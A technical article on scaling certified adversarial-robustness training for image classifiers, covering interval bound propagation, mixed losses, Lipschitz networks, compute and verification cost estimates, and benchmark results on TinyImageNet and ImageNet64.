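# Scaling certified training to large models and datasets

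## What certified training guarantees and what counts as large scale

Certified training trains neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove, for a given input, that no small change to that input alters the network's answer. Almost all of the work concerns image classifiers. An adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixel values too slight for a person to see, can switch the class an ordinary image classifier predicts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first proposed defences that worked against the attacks then known, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. A proof avoids this cycle because it covers every perturbation below a stated size, however an attacker finds it.

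Certified training methods began with small networks and small images, and it is still unclear how well they scale to the sizes that are normal elsewhere in computer vision. The two main families are bound-based losses, which train a network on worst-case estimates of its outputs, and Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes.

### The guarantee and how researchers measure it

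Researchers use two definitions of a "small" change. Both treat an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. At ε = 2/255, an attacker may shift every value at once, each by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so changing one value more leaves less room to change the others. A radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps to one value if the others stay fixed, or about 0.65 of a step to each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image.

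A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same class everywhere in the ball. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties, since a network may be very hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it. A certificate also covers only stability, so it can be valid even when the network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog.

The usual metrics therefore count only correct answers. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack has searched the ball. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the ball. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and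 that has a robustness proof at the stated radius.

For a given network, radius and set of test images, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack, because a certificate means that the ball around an image contains no misclassified image for an attack to find. An image can withstand the attack without being certified, either because the attack missed an adversarial image or because the network is robust there but the proof search ended without a proof. True robust accuracy, which nobody can compute exactly at scale, lies between the two figures.

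The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be enormous. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a network on PGD attacks alone (adversarial training). On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, but they put its certified accuracy at about zero. They based that estimate on only ten images, none of which received a proof within 1,000 seconds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) checked 500 images for similar networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. Adversarially trained networks are probably much more robust than anyone can prove.

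Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, the program that searches for the proof. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, ran several verifiers on the same CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Interval arithmetic, which needs the least computation, certified no images. Adding CROWN, which bounds each unit's behaviour between straight lines, raised the figure to 52.37%. Branch-and-bound verification, which splits the problem into cases and had up to 30 minutes per image, reached 63.78%. A reported figure therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as the network. It also depends on the test images. One TinyImageNet network in the paper has 32.6% certified accuracy but 32.30% accuracy under attack, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same images, but the certified figure covers only 500.

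### Bound-based losses

The standard way to get bounds during training is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made practical for larger networks. It replaces each number in the network by an interval that is sure to contain it. Take an affine layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. If the input intervals have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output intervals have

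midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x). It never decreases as x grows, so an interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

A network with two inputs shows the procedure. Let the input be (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, so that x₁ lies in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5]. The first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3 and h₂ = x₁ + x₂.

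The midpoint of h₁ is 0.1 and its half-width is 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, which gives [−0.2, 0.4]. The midpoint of h₂ is 1.0 and its half-width is 0.2, which gives [0.8, 1.2]. The ReLU cuts the first interval to [0, 0.4] and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose h₁ lies in [0, 0.4] and h₂ in [0.8, 1.2], and the score of the correct class A is h₁ + h₂ while the score of class B is 2h₁. Bounding the two scores separately puts A in [0.8, 1.6] and B in [0, 0.8]. These bounds allow a tie at 0.8, so they can't certify the prediction. Gowal and colleagues instead merge the last layer with the subtraction of the two scores and bound the difference directly. The difference A − B simplifies to h₂ − h₁, which is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the prediction is certified.

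The true minimum of A − B over the ball is 0.6. The interval bound is lower because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs at the input (0.7, 0.3), with the smallest h₂, which occurs at (0.5, 0.3), and no single input gives both. Interval arithmetic loses such dependencies at every layer, so the bounds loosen with depth.

To train on these bounds, write zᵢ for the correct class's score minus the score of class i. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, then takes the form

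loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ)),

with the sum running over all the wrong classes. The loss falls as any zᵢ rises. Now replace each zᵢ by a lower bound that holds throughout the ball. Every term in the sum becomes at least as large as it is at any image in the ball, so the result is at least as large as the worst loss in the ball. An attack errs in the other direction. It evaluates the loss at one particular image, which cannot beat the maximum:

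loss at the attacked image ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound-based loss.

In the example, an attack that stops at (0.5, 0.35) finds a difference of 0.75 and a loss of 0.387. The true worst-case loss is 0.437, and the interval bound on it is 0.513. With more than two classes, there is a second source of slack because each lower bound may come from a different image.

Driving the upper bound down makes the network provably robust, and Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt during training until the loose interval bounds become tight. They do so at a heavy price in standard accuracy. Most recent work therefore uses mixed losses, which combine the two ends of the inequality. MTL-IBP, one of the versions that De Palma and colleagues introduced, is

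(1 − α) × loss at the attacked image + α × loss on the IBP bounds.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure IBP training, and practitioners choose a value in between. Their CC-IBP applies the same weighted average to the score differences zᵢ, then computes the loss once. An earlier method, SABR, reaches a similar compromise by computing interval bounds only over a small box around the attacked image.

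The weight on the bounds, α, is often tiny. For CC-IBP, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, 0.05 on ImageNet64, and 0.5 only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss in the example above is 0.388, below the true worst case of 0.437. A mixed loss therefore provides no guarantee by itself, so the certificate has to come from the verifier after training. De Palma and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a closer estimate of the true worst-case loss reliably gives a better network, and it did not hold.

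The benchmark by Mao and colleagues shows the benefit of the mixture. The three networks below share an architecture that reaches 91.27% standard accuracy when trained without regard to robustness.

| Training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Pure bound-based (IBP) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
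| Mixed (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

With pure IBP training, almost every image that survives the attack is also certified, but standard accuracy falls by 24 points. With the mixed loss, about 3% of images survive the attack without being certified, but certified accuracy is eight points higher than with pure IBP.

### Lipschitz networks

The second family needs no search for a proof. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose this holds for a network's vector of class scores, with both changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, and let a perturbation have length d. The score vector then moves by at most L·d. The lead of the top class over a given rival is the score vector multiplied by a vector with +1 in one place, −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·d.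 The narrowest lead is the margin, and the prediction cannot change while d is smaller than

certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

If the top two scores are 1.4 and 0.9 and L = 1, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is about 0.354. The image is certified at 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282) but not at 108/255 (0.424), and checking any other radius requires no second forward pass.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) turned the formula into a training rule. It adds √2·c·L to every score except the correct one before computing the loss, which trains the network to score the correct class above the others by the margin needed to certify a radius c.

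Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but usually one too large to certify a useful radius. Ten layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 2 yield L = 1,024, and a margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of about 0.0003. Scaling up the scores does not help, because it increases L and the margin by the same factor. The common remedy is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz, and then to train for large margins. This simplifies the proof, but the constraint on the architecture leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

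Intervals suit ℓ∞ perturbations because an ℓ∞ ball is a box. An ℓ2 ball has to be enclosed in a box, and Mao and colleagues point out that the box for a ball of radius 1 covers every possible image. Lipschitz networks are less tied to ℓ2 than intervals are to ℓ∞. The same derivation works for ℓ∞ with 2 in place of √2, and SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design for ℓ∞, has a higher certified accuracy than every interval-trained network in De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

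A third approach, randomized smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. The certified ℓ2 radius grows with that class's share of the votes. A finite number of copies gives only an estimate of this share, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty, and a higher probability requires more copies.

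### Datasets and customary radii

The easiest common benchmark is MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, usually tested at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3. Mao and colleagues certified more than 98% of its test images at 0.1 and more than 93% at 0.3, which leaves little room for scale to improve the results. Work on harder images mostly uses the five datasets below.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Training / evaluation images | Customary ℓ∞ radii | Customary ℓ2 radii |
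|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | rarely used | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet64 | 64 × 64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | 1/255 | rarely used |
| ImageNet | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 / 50,000 | rarely used | 36/255, 1 |

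Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that work on Lipschitz networks usually uses an ImageNet radius of 36/255, while work on randomized smoothing usually uses 1. They trained a separate network for each radius because the two are so far apart.

Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 on a 64 × 64 colour image contains perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.43, about three times the customary ℓ2 radius of 36/255. An ℓ2 certificate at that radius therefore does not imply an ℓ∞ certificate at 1/255, and certified accuracies for the two norms should not be ranked together.

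Researchers working on bound-based methods commonly tune their settings on the same images they report results on, as De Palma acknowledges. The proof for each image is still valid, but the published percentages probably make the methods look slightly better than they are. The number of evaluation images also varies. Gowal and colleagues evaluated their ImageNet64 network on 10,000 validation images, while later researchers used all 50,000.

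### Seven layers against billions of parameters

Most recent bound-based work uses one architecture, CNN-7, on every dataset. It has five convolutional layers with 64 or 128 filters each, followed by two fully connected layers. Gowal and colleagues counted 17 million parameters in a network with the same layers but without the batch normalization that later authors added.

CNN-7's 17 million parameters make it look closer to ordinary practice than it is. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier for the past decade, has roughly 25 million parameters spread over 50 layers. In CNN-7, the first fully connected layer joins 32,768 inputs to 512 units and so holds 16.8 million of the parameters, while all five convolutional layers together have about 0.4 million. A deep stack of learned filters matters most for recognising complicated images, and by that measure CNN-7 is a very small network.

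CNN-7 has limited accuracy on harder datasets even without certified training. Mao and colleagues trained it on TinyImageNet with standard training and reached 47.96% standard accuracy. A certified CNN-7 is unlikely to do better, so part of the low certified accuracy on TinyImageNet comes from the network rather than the certification requirement. A larger network could help, but a bound-based loss adds computation to every training step, and its intervals widen with each layer.

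Lipschitz networks have grown much further, although according to Hu and colleagues most still follow small, older designs with at most 32 million parameters, while ordinary transformers have billions. The networks in their own comparison range from 18 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest was trained only on TinyImageNet. Their LipNeXt models for ImageNet have one and two billion. "Large scale" therefore still means ImageNet64, or any network much deeper or wider than CNN-7, for bound-based losses, but for Lipschitz networks it means ImageNet itself and parameter counts unremarkable in an ordinary vision model.

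## Estimating the time and memory a bound-based loss needs

A bound-based run has two costs: the training, and the search for proofs afterwards. The training time is roughly

number of steps × T × cost multiplier,

where T is the time of one standard training step (a forward pass on a batch and a backward pass for the gradients) and the multiplier depends on the loss. The verification time is the number of test images times the average search per image. T takes a few minutes to measure on the hardware at hand, and published runs give reasonable values for the rest.

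### The work in one training step

At every affine layer, IBP does one multiplication for the midpoints and one for the half-widths, in both the forward pass and the gradient computation, so it takes about twice as long as standard training. It also uses more memory, because it must keep two numbers per unit until it has computed the gradients. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that IBP training of CNN-7 took 1.9 to 2.0 times as long as standard training and used 1.6 to 1.7 times the memory.

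Linear relaxations such as CROWN give tighter bounds at a higher price. The two-input network from the previous section shows how they work. There the lead of class A over class B is h₂ − ReLU(h₁), with h₁ in [−0.2, 0.4]. The ReLU bends at zero, and CROWN replaces it with the straight line through its two end points:

ReLU(h₁) ≤ 0.667h₁ + 0.133.

Substituting this line, and then the formulas for h₁ and h₂, gives

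A − B ≥ 0.333x₁ + 2.333x₂ − 0.333.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is 0.533, compared with 0.4 from interval arithmetic and a true minimum of 0.6. The linear bound is tighter because the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to the two hidden units partly cancel before we choose the worst case.

In a deeper network, the program carries the coefficients back one layer at a time, and the sign of each coefficient determines whether the program uses a line above the ReLU or below it. One such pass takes about as much computation as a backward pass for gradients but bounds only one output. A certificate requires a bound for every wrong class, which means 9 passes on CIFAR-10, 199 on TinyImageNet and 999 on ImageNet64. Memory grows proportionally, because each image in the batch needs a separate row of coefficients for each wrong class.

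The lines also require an interval for the input of every ReLU. Full CROWN computes these intervals by running a backward pass from every hidden unit. On a CIFAR-10 image, CNN-7 has 65,536 units in its first layer alone, which rules out full CROWN for training. The hybrid CROWN-IBP takes the hidden intervals from IBP and runs backward passes only from the outputs, so it needs one pass per class.

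Mixed losses combine plain IBP bounds with an attack. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, which takes about T. Mao and colleagues estimate (M + 2)T for both SABR and MTL-IBP, where M is the number of attack steps. For MTL-IBP, (M + 3)T seems closer to the full count, since its loss also includes a term for the attacked image. De Palma used one attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where he used eight, so the multiplier on the larger datasets is about 4.

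The computation some mixed methods need depends on the number of classes. TAPS splits the network in two, propagates intervals through the first part and attacks the second part separately for each class. In Mao and colleagues' TinyImageNet runs, training took 19 hours with IBP, 42 with MTL-IBP and 78 with TAPS.

### Loss fusion

Xu and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of classes from CROWN-IBP with a technique they call loss fusion. Training needs a bound on the loss, not a separate bound on each score difference zᵢ, so they treat the loss as the output of the network:

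1. Write the cross-entropy as log S, with S = 1 + Σ e^(−zᵢ). The logarithm is increasing, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss.
2. Use IBP to find an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each zᵢ.
3. Replace each exponential with the straight line joining its values at lᵢ and uᵢ. The curve e^(−z) bends upwards, so it stays below this line throughout the interval.
4. Add the lines together. The sum is a single linear function of the scores, however many classes there are.
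5. Carry that one function back to the input as in CROWN, find its maximum over the ball and take the logarithm.

In the example, IBP puts z in [0.4, 1.2], and the line is 0.855 − 0.461z. The backward pass gives z ≥ 0.533, so S is at most 1.609 and the loss is at most 0.475. Plain IBP gave a bound of 0.513, and the true worst-case loss is 0.437. CROWN-IBP without fusion would substitute 0.533 directly into the loss and get 0.462, so the fused bound is slightly looser here. Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight when both methods start from the same intervals for zᵢ, but they add that this condition generally fails in practice because the fused version takes those intervals from IBP.

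The savings are large. The table shows the time per epoch and the total memory that Xu and colleagues measured on four GTX 1080 Ti cards with 44 GB in total, using batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for TinyImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Standard | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 12 s, 4.4 GB | 22 s, 7.1 GB | 56 s, 20.5 GB | 33 s, 10.3 GB |
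| CNN-7, TinyImageNet | 57 s, 4.2 GB | 112 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 10.6 GB |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 19 s, 7.2 GB | 44 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 75 s, 22.0 GB |
| WideResNet, TinyImageNet | 133 s, 10.9 GB | 408 s, 24.1 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39.1 GB |

They also ran each method with the largest batch that fit in memory. For CNN-7 on TinyImageNet, CROWN-IBP without fusion fit 12 images per batch and took 4,344 seconds per epoch. With fusion, it fit 600 and took 98 seconds. At those speeds, 400 epochs would take about 20 days without fusion and 11 hours with it.

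### Radius schedules

Bound-based training starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually, because the intervals of a freshly initialized network are very wide. A unit in one of CNN-7's later convolutions adds up 9 × 128 = 1,152 inputs. With ordinary random weights, positive and negative contributions largely cancel in the unit's output, but not in its half-width, which is computed with |W|. The half-width therefore grows roughly 40-fold per layer before the ReLU removes part of it. If training started at the full radius, the first bounds would carry almost no information about the image.

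Xu and colleagues raised the radius exponentially for the first 40% of the ramp and linearly after that, ending 10% above the radius used for testing. The ramp took 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, 400 on TinyImageNet and 80 on ImageNet64, not counting the standard training before it or the IBP training after it. The stated totals are 2,000, 800 and 240 epochs, although the phases listed for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet add up to 2,100 and 1,000.

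The time an epoch takes depends on its phase. The ImageNet64 run had 100 standard epochs, 80 ramp epochs and 60 pure IBP epochs, and it used the linear bounds only during the ramp. With the WideResNet multipliers from TinyImageNet (4.8 for fused CROWN-IBP and 3.1 for IBP), the 240 epochs take as long as about 665 standard ones. At the measured speed, that is roughly 13 days on the four cards.

Shi and colleagues shortened these schedules in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). According to Mao and colleagues, Shi's group rescaled the initial weights to keep interval growth constant across layers, added a regularizer that controls which ReLUs are active, and found that batch normalization before every ReLU helps. Later IBP-based methods adopted all three changes. De Palma applies the regularizer only during the ramp, with a weight of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on the two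 larger datasets.

| Dataset and radius | Xu and colleagues: ramp / total epochs | De Palma: ramp / total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 800 / 2,000 | 80 / 260 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 400 / 800 | 80 / 160 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 80 / 240 | 20 / 80 |

The training loss also changed between the two columns, so the initialization and the regularizer may not account for the whole reduction.

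### Branch-and-bound after training

Branch-and-bound verification picks a ReLU whose input interval contains zero and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. It repeats this until it has settled every case. Because n such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, every practical verifier has a time limit. De Palma allows 600 seconds per image, and Mao and colleagues allow 1,000. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) allows 400 seconds for branch-and-bound within an overall limit of 1,000.

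If every search on a 10,000-image test set ran to its time limit, verification on one GPU would take 69 days with a limit of 600 seconds per image, or 116 days with a limit of 1,000. Real runs are much shorter because misclassified images need no search, and an attack quickly shows that many others are not robust. For the remaining images, Melis and colleagues try IBP, CROWN and a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its lines, and start branch-and-bound only if all three fail. Mao and colleagues needed 75 hours to verify an MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an average of 27 seconds per image.

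The training loss affects how many images need branch-and-bound, the slow stage of verification. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval arithmetic alone certified 54.22% of the test images for the pure IBP network of Mao and colleagues, less than two points below its final certified accuracy. For their MTL-IBP network, interval arithmetic certified 0.62% and CROWN-IBP bounds certified 23.31%, so branch-and-bound had to supply most of the proofs. A small weight on the bounds therefore moves much of the work from training to verification, while Lipschitz networks avoid this extra verification work.

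Published verification times for TinyImageNet differ by a factor of 30. Mao and colleagues report 1.4 hours for MTL-IBP, Melis and colleagues report 43 hours for their own method, and De Palma reports an estimated 45 hours for CC-IBP. In the 1.4-hour run, 76 images survived the attack but were not certified. At the limit of 1,000 seconds per image, those images alone would have taken 21 hours, so most of the searches must have stopped early. The two higher figures are therefore a safer basis for a budget.

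### A full estimate for CNN-7 on ImageNet64

Suppose we want to forecast how long it will take to train CNN-7 with CC-IBP on ImageNet64 for 80 epochs, using only a run on TinyImageNet. We can check the forecast against De Palma's run times, because he measured both datasets on the same Nvidia RTX 8000.

His TinyImageNet run processed 100,000 images in each of 160 epochs and took 52,460 seconds, or 305 images per second. ImageNet64 images are the same size, and 80 epochs would process 80 × 1,281,167 = 102.5 million images. Verification on TinyImageNet took an estimated 16.1 seconds per image, and ImageNet64 has 50,000 evaluation images.

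| Stage | Forecast from TinyImageNet | De Palma's ImageNet64 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 102.5 million ÷ 305 per second = 3.9 days | 3.6 days |
| Verification | 50,000 × 16.1 seconds = 9.3 days | 9.0 days |
| Total | 13.2 days | 12.6 days |

The forecast is within 10% for both stages, even though ImageNet64 has five times as many classes. The verification figures are less certain because De Palma extrapolated them from 500 images per dataset. On ImageNet64, those 500 took about 7,800 seconds, equal to just 13 searches that run to the 600-second limit, so a few more or fewer hard images could change the estimate by tens of percent. If all 50,000 searches ran to the limit, verification would take 347 days. Only about 26% of the images are classified correctly, which lowers this maximum to 90 days.

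Measurements by Xu and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of the memory needed. With 100 TinyImageNet images cropped to 56 × 56, CNN-7 needed 4.2 GB for standard training and 7.1 GB for IBP. A mixed loss needs at most the sum, 11.3 GB. Scaling this to De Palma's batch of 128 and to full 64 × 64 images gives about 19 GB. The true figure is probably lower, because the weights take up the same space whatever the batch size.

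Tuning can easily take longer than the final run. Trying five values of α takes 18 days of training on this card. Verifying all five networks in full would add 45 days, but verifying a 500-image subset takes about two hours per network. At a certified accuracy near 14%, the standard error on 500 images is 1.6 percentage points, so the subset is enough to rule out poor settings but not to rank close ones. Each image is a separate problem, so ten GPUs finish the final verification in about a tenth of the time. Training with an adversarially trained teacher, as De Palma proposes, raises the total from 12.6 to about 19 days, mostly because the resulting network takes longer to verify.

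An estimate made on one machine transfers poorly to another. A 160-epoch TinyImageNet run with CNN-7 and a mixed loss took 15 hours for De Palma on an RTX 8000, 25 hours for Melis and colleagues on a slice of an A100, and 42 hours for Mao and colleagues on an L4. The three runs also used different code and attack settings.

### Adjusting the estimate for classes, pixels and depth

The multipliers for IBP, fused CROWN-IBP and single-step mixed losses depend little on the dataset, because adding classes enlarges only the last layer, which has about a million weights on ImageNet64. TAPS and unfused CROWN-IBP are exceptions because they repeat part of the work for every class. In verification, De Palma combines the score differences for all the classes into one problem. On the two larger datasets, he first drops the classes already ruled out by bounds that take less computation.

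The number of pixels mainly affects T. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 images quadruples the arithmetic in the convolutions, but De Palma's throughput fell only from 813 to 305 images per second, a factor of 2.7. CNN-7's first fully connected layer also grows with the image area, from 16.8 million weights to 67 million. Mao and colleagues avoided this growth on TinyImageNet by doubling the stride of the last convolution. Full CROWN scales much worse, because quadrupling the pixels requires about four times as many backward passes, each with four times the arithmetic.

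T and the memory for stored values grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The effect of extra layers on verification time is harder to predict because it depends on how many ReLUs have an input interval that contains zero. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that 1.26% of ReLUs had such an interval after pure IBP training and 3.42% after MTL-IBP. Each of these ReLUs can double the number of cases to check, so the only reliable way to estimate how long a deeper network will take to verify is to train it and time verification on a few hundred images.

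## Running bound-based training on TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the best networks trained without a teacher or extra images certify about 31% of the test images on TinyImageNet and 14% on ImageNet64. Both figures are roughly twice those of the first attempts. On TinyImageNet, about two thirds of the improvement came from new losses and the rest from better settings for existing ones.

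### ImageNet64 since 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained the first provably robust network for ImageNet64. It was a WideResNet-10-10, a 10-layer residual network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer, and they certified 6.13% of the validation images. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but correct on only 0.1% of images, so the result was low but better than trivial. Their training loss was a weighted average of the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image and the loss on the IBP bounds. The weight on the bounds rose from zero to one half by the end of training.

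Xu and colleagues replaced the pure interval bounds with CROWN-IBP and loss fusion, again on a WideResNet. They tested on the central 56 × 56 pixels of each image, about three quarters of its area, and certified robustness with interval arithmetic alone. The network withstood a PGD attack on 10.26% of the images and was certified robust on 8.73%, so a stronger verifier could have raised certified accuracy by at most about 1.5 points.

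*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) set the next record with SortNet, a Lipschitz network in which each unit shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. If no input moves by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list does either, so the output also moves by at most ε. This makes the network 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. SortNet certified 9.54% of the images with 22 times less training than the previous best method, although its standard accuracy was slightly lower.

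Mixed losses then raised both accuracies on the much smaller CNN-7. De Palma and colleagues trained it with SABR and with Exp-IBP, a mixed loss that averages the logarithms of the attacked loss and the IBP loss. De Palma later returned to CC-IBP, cut its weight on the bounds from 0.05 to 0.005, and doubled the width of the second-to-last layer to 1,024 units. The table below shows his CC-IBP result, averaged over six runs, alongside the earlier results he collected.

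| Method on ImageNet64, ε = 1/255 | Year | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | WideResNet-10-10 | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2020 | WideResNet | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| SortNet | 2022 | SortNet | 14.79% | 9.54% |
| SABR | 2023 | CNN-7 | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | CNN-7 | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| CC-IBP | 2026 | CNN-7 | 26.41% | 13.56% |

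Certified accuracy has risen since 2020 because networks classify more images correctly, not because a larger share of those images can be certified. Xu and colleagues certified 54% of the images their network classified correctly. De Palma certified 51% for the CC-IBP network, even with branch-and-bound verification.

All of these results are for images shrunk to 64 × 64. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues compared the best certified and uncertified results on ImageNet. An adversarially trained network had 57.70% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255, while the best certified accuracy they could cite was SortNet's 9.54%, at 1/255 and on the downscaled images. Neither this comparison nor De Palma's 2026 one includes a bound-based ℓ∞ result at full resolution, so neither provides a target for a full-resolution run, though such a result may exist elsewhere.

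### New losses and better tuning on TinyImageNet

TinyImageNet is small enough for researchers to train the same method many times, so they can separate the effect of a loss from the effect of its settings. The best early network on this dataset was a WideResNet that Xu and colleagues trained and tested on 56 × 56 crops. It had 27.82% standard and 15.86% certified accuracy. SortNet later reached 25.69% standard and 18.18% certified accuracy.

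Mao and colleagues suspected that researchers had tuned their own methods more carefully than the older methods they compared them with. They retrained six methods on CNN-7 in a single codebase, systematically searched each method's settings, and verified every network with the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched more widely for four of the methods, using 64 × 64 images and another branch-and-bound verifier, αβ-CROWN. Each cell below gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues selected two networks per method for comparison with the results of Mao's group and the original papers, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

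| Method on TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Earlier literature | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TAPS | 28.34% / 20.82% | 28.64% / 21.58% | not tested |
| STAPS (TAPS with SABR's small boxes) | 28.98% / 22.16% | 30.63% / 22.31% | not tested |
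| MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

In earlier papers, SABR, TAPS and STAPS had certified accuracy 2.5 to 4.2 points higher than CROWN-IBP. After Mao's group retuned all the methods, CROWN-IBP beat SABR and TAPS and trailed STAPS by only 0.2 points. Better tuning of the older method removed almost all of the newer methods' apparent advantage.

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP held up much better. It was 8.2 points in the literature, 7.9 in Mao's benchmark and 9.1 in the wider search. Certified accuracy rose by 12.8 points from the published IBP result to the best MTL-IBP result. Tuning accounts for 3.7 of those points (29%) if it comes before the change of loss, and 4.6 (36%) if it comes after. The change of loss accounts for the remaining 9.1 or 8.2 points.

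SABR gained 8.4 points, as much as the published gap between IBP and MTL-IBP, with no change to the loss. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, propagated intervals over a box 0.4 times as wide as the full perturbation region and trained on 56 × 56 crops. De Palma used a ratio of 0.004 and reached 41.13% standard and 26.46% certified accuracy. De Palma's larger crops may explain some of the improvement, but the smaller box probably explains most of it.

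The three main mixed losses, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, performed almost identically when De Palma tuned them in the same way, with standard accuracy between 41.1% and 41.3% and certified accuracy between 26.4% and 26.5%. This supports the earlier argument by De Palma and colleagues that a loss mainly needs one adjustable parameter that can move it all the way from adversarial training to IBP training, and that the exact formula in between matters much less.

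### Ranking methods across the whole trade-off

A single pair of accuracies can still mislead, because any mixed loss can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Mao's group tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma's group tuned for the sum of standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen's group instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network matches or beats on both accuracies.

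They ran 300 trials per method using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to pick the next settings to try. To save time, they scored the trials with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds and ran branch-and-bound only on the best networks, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

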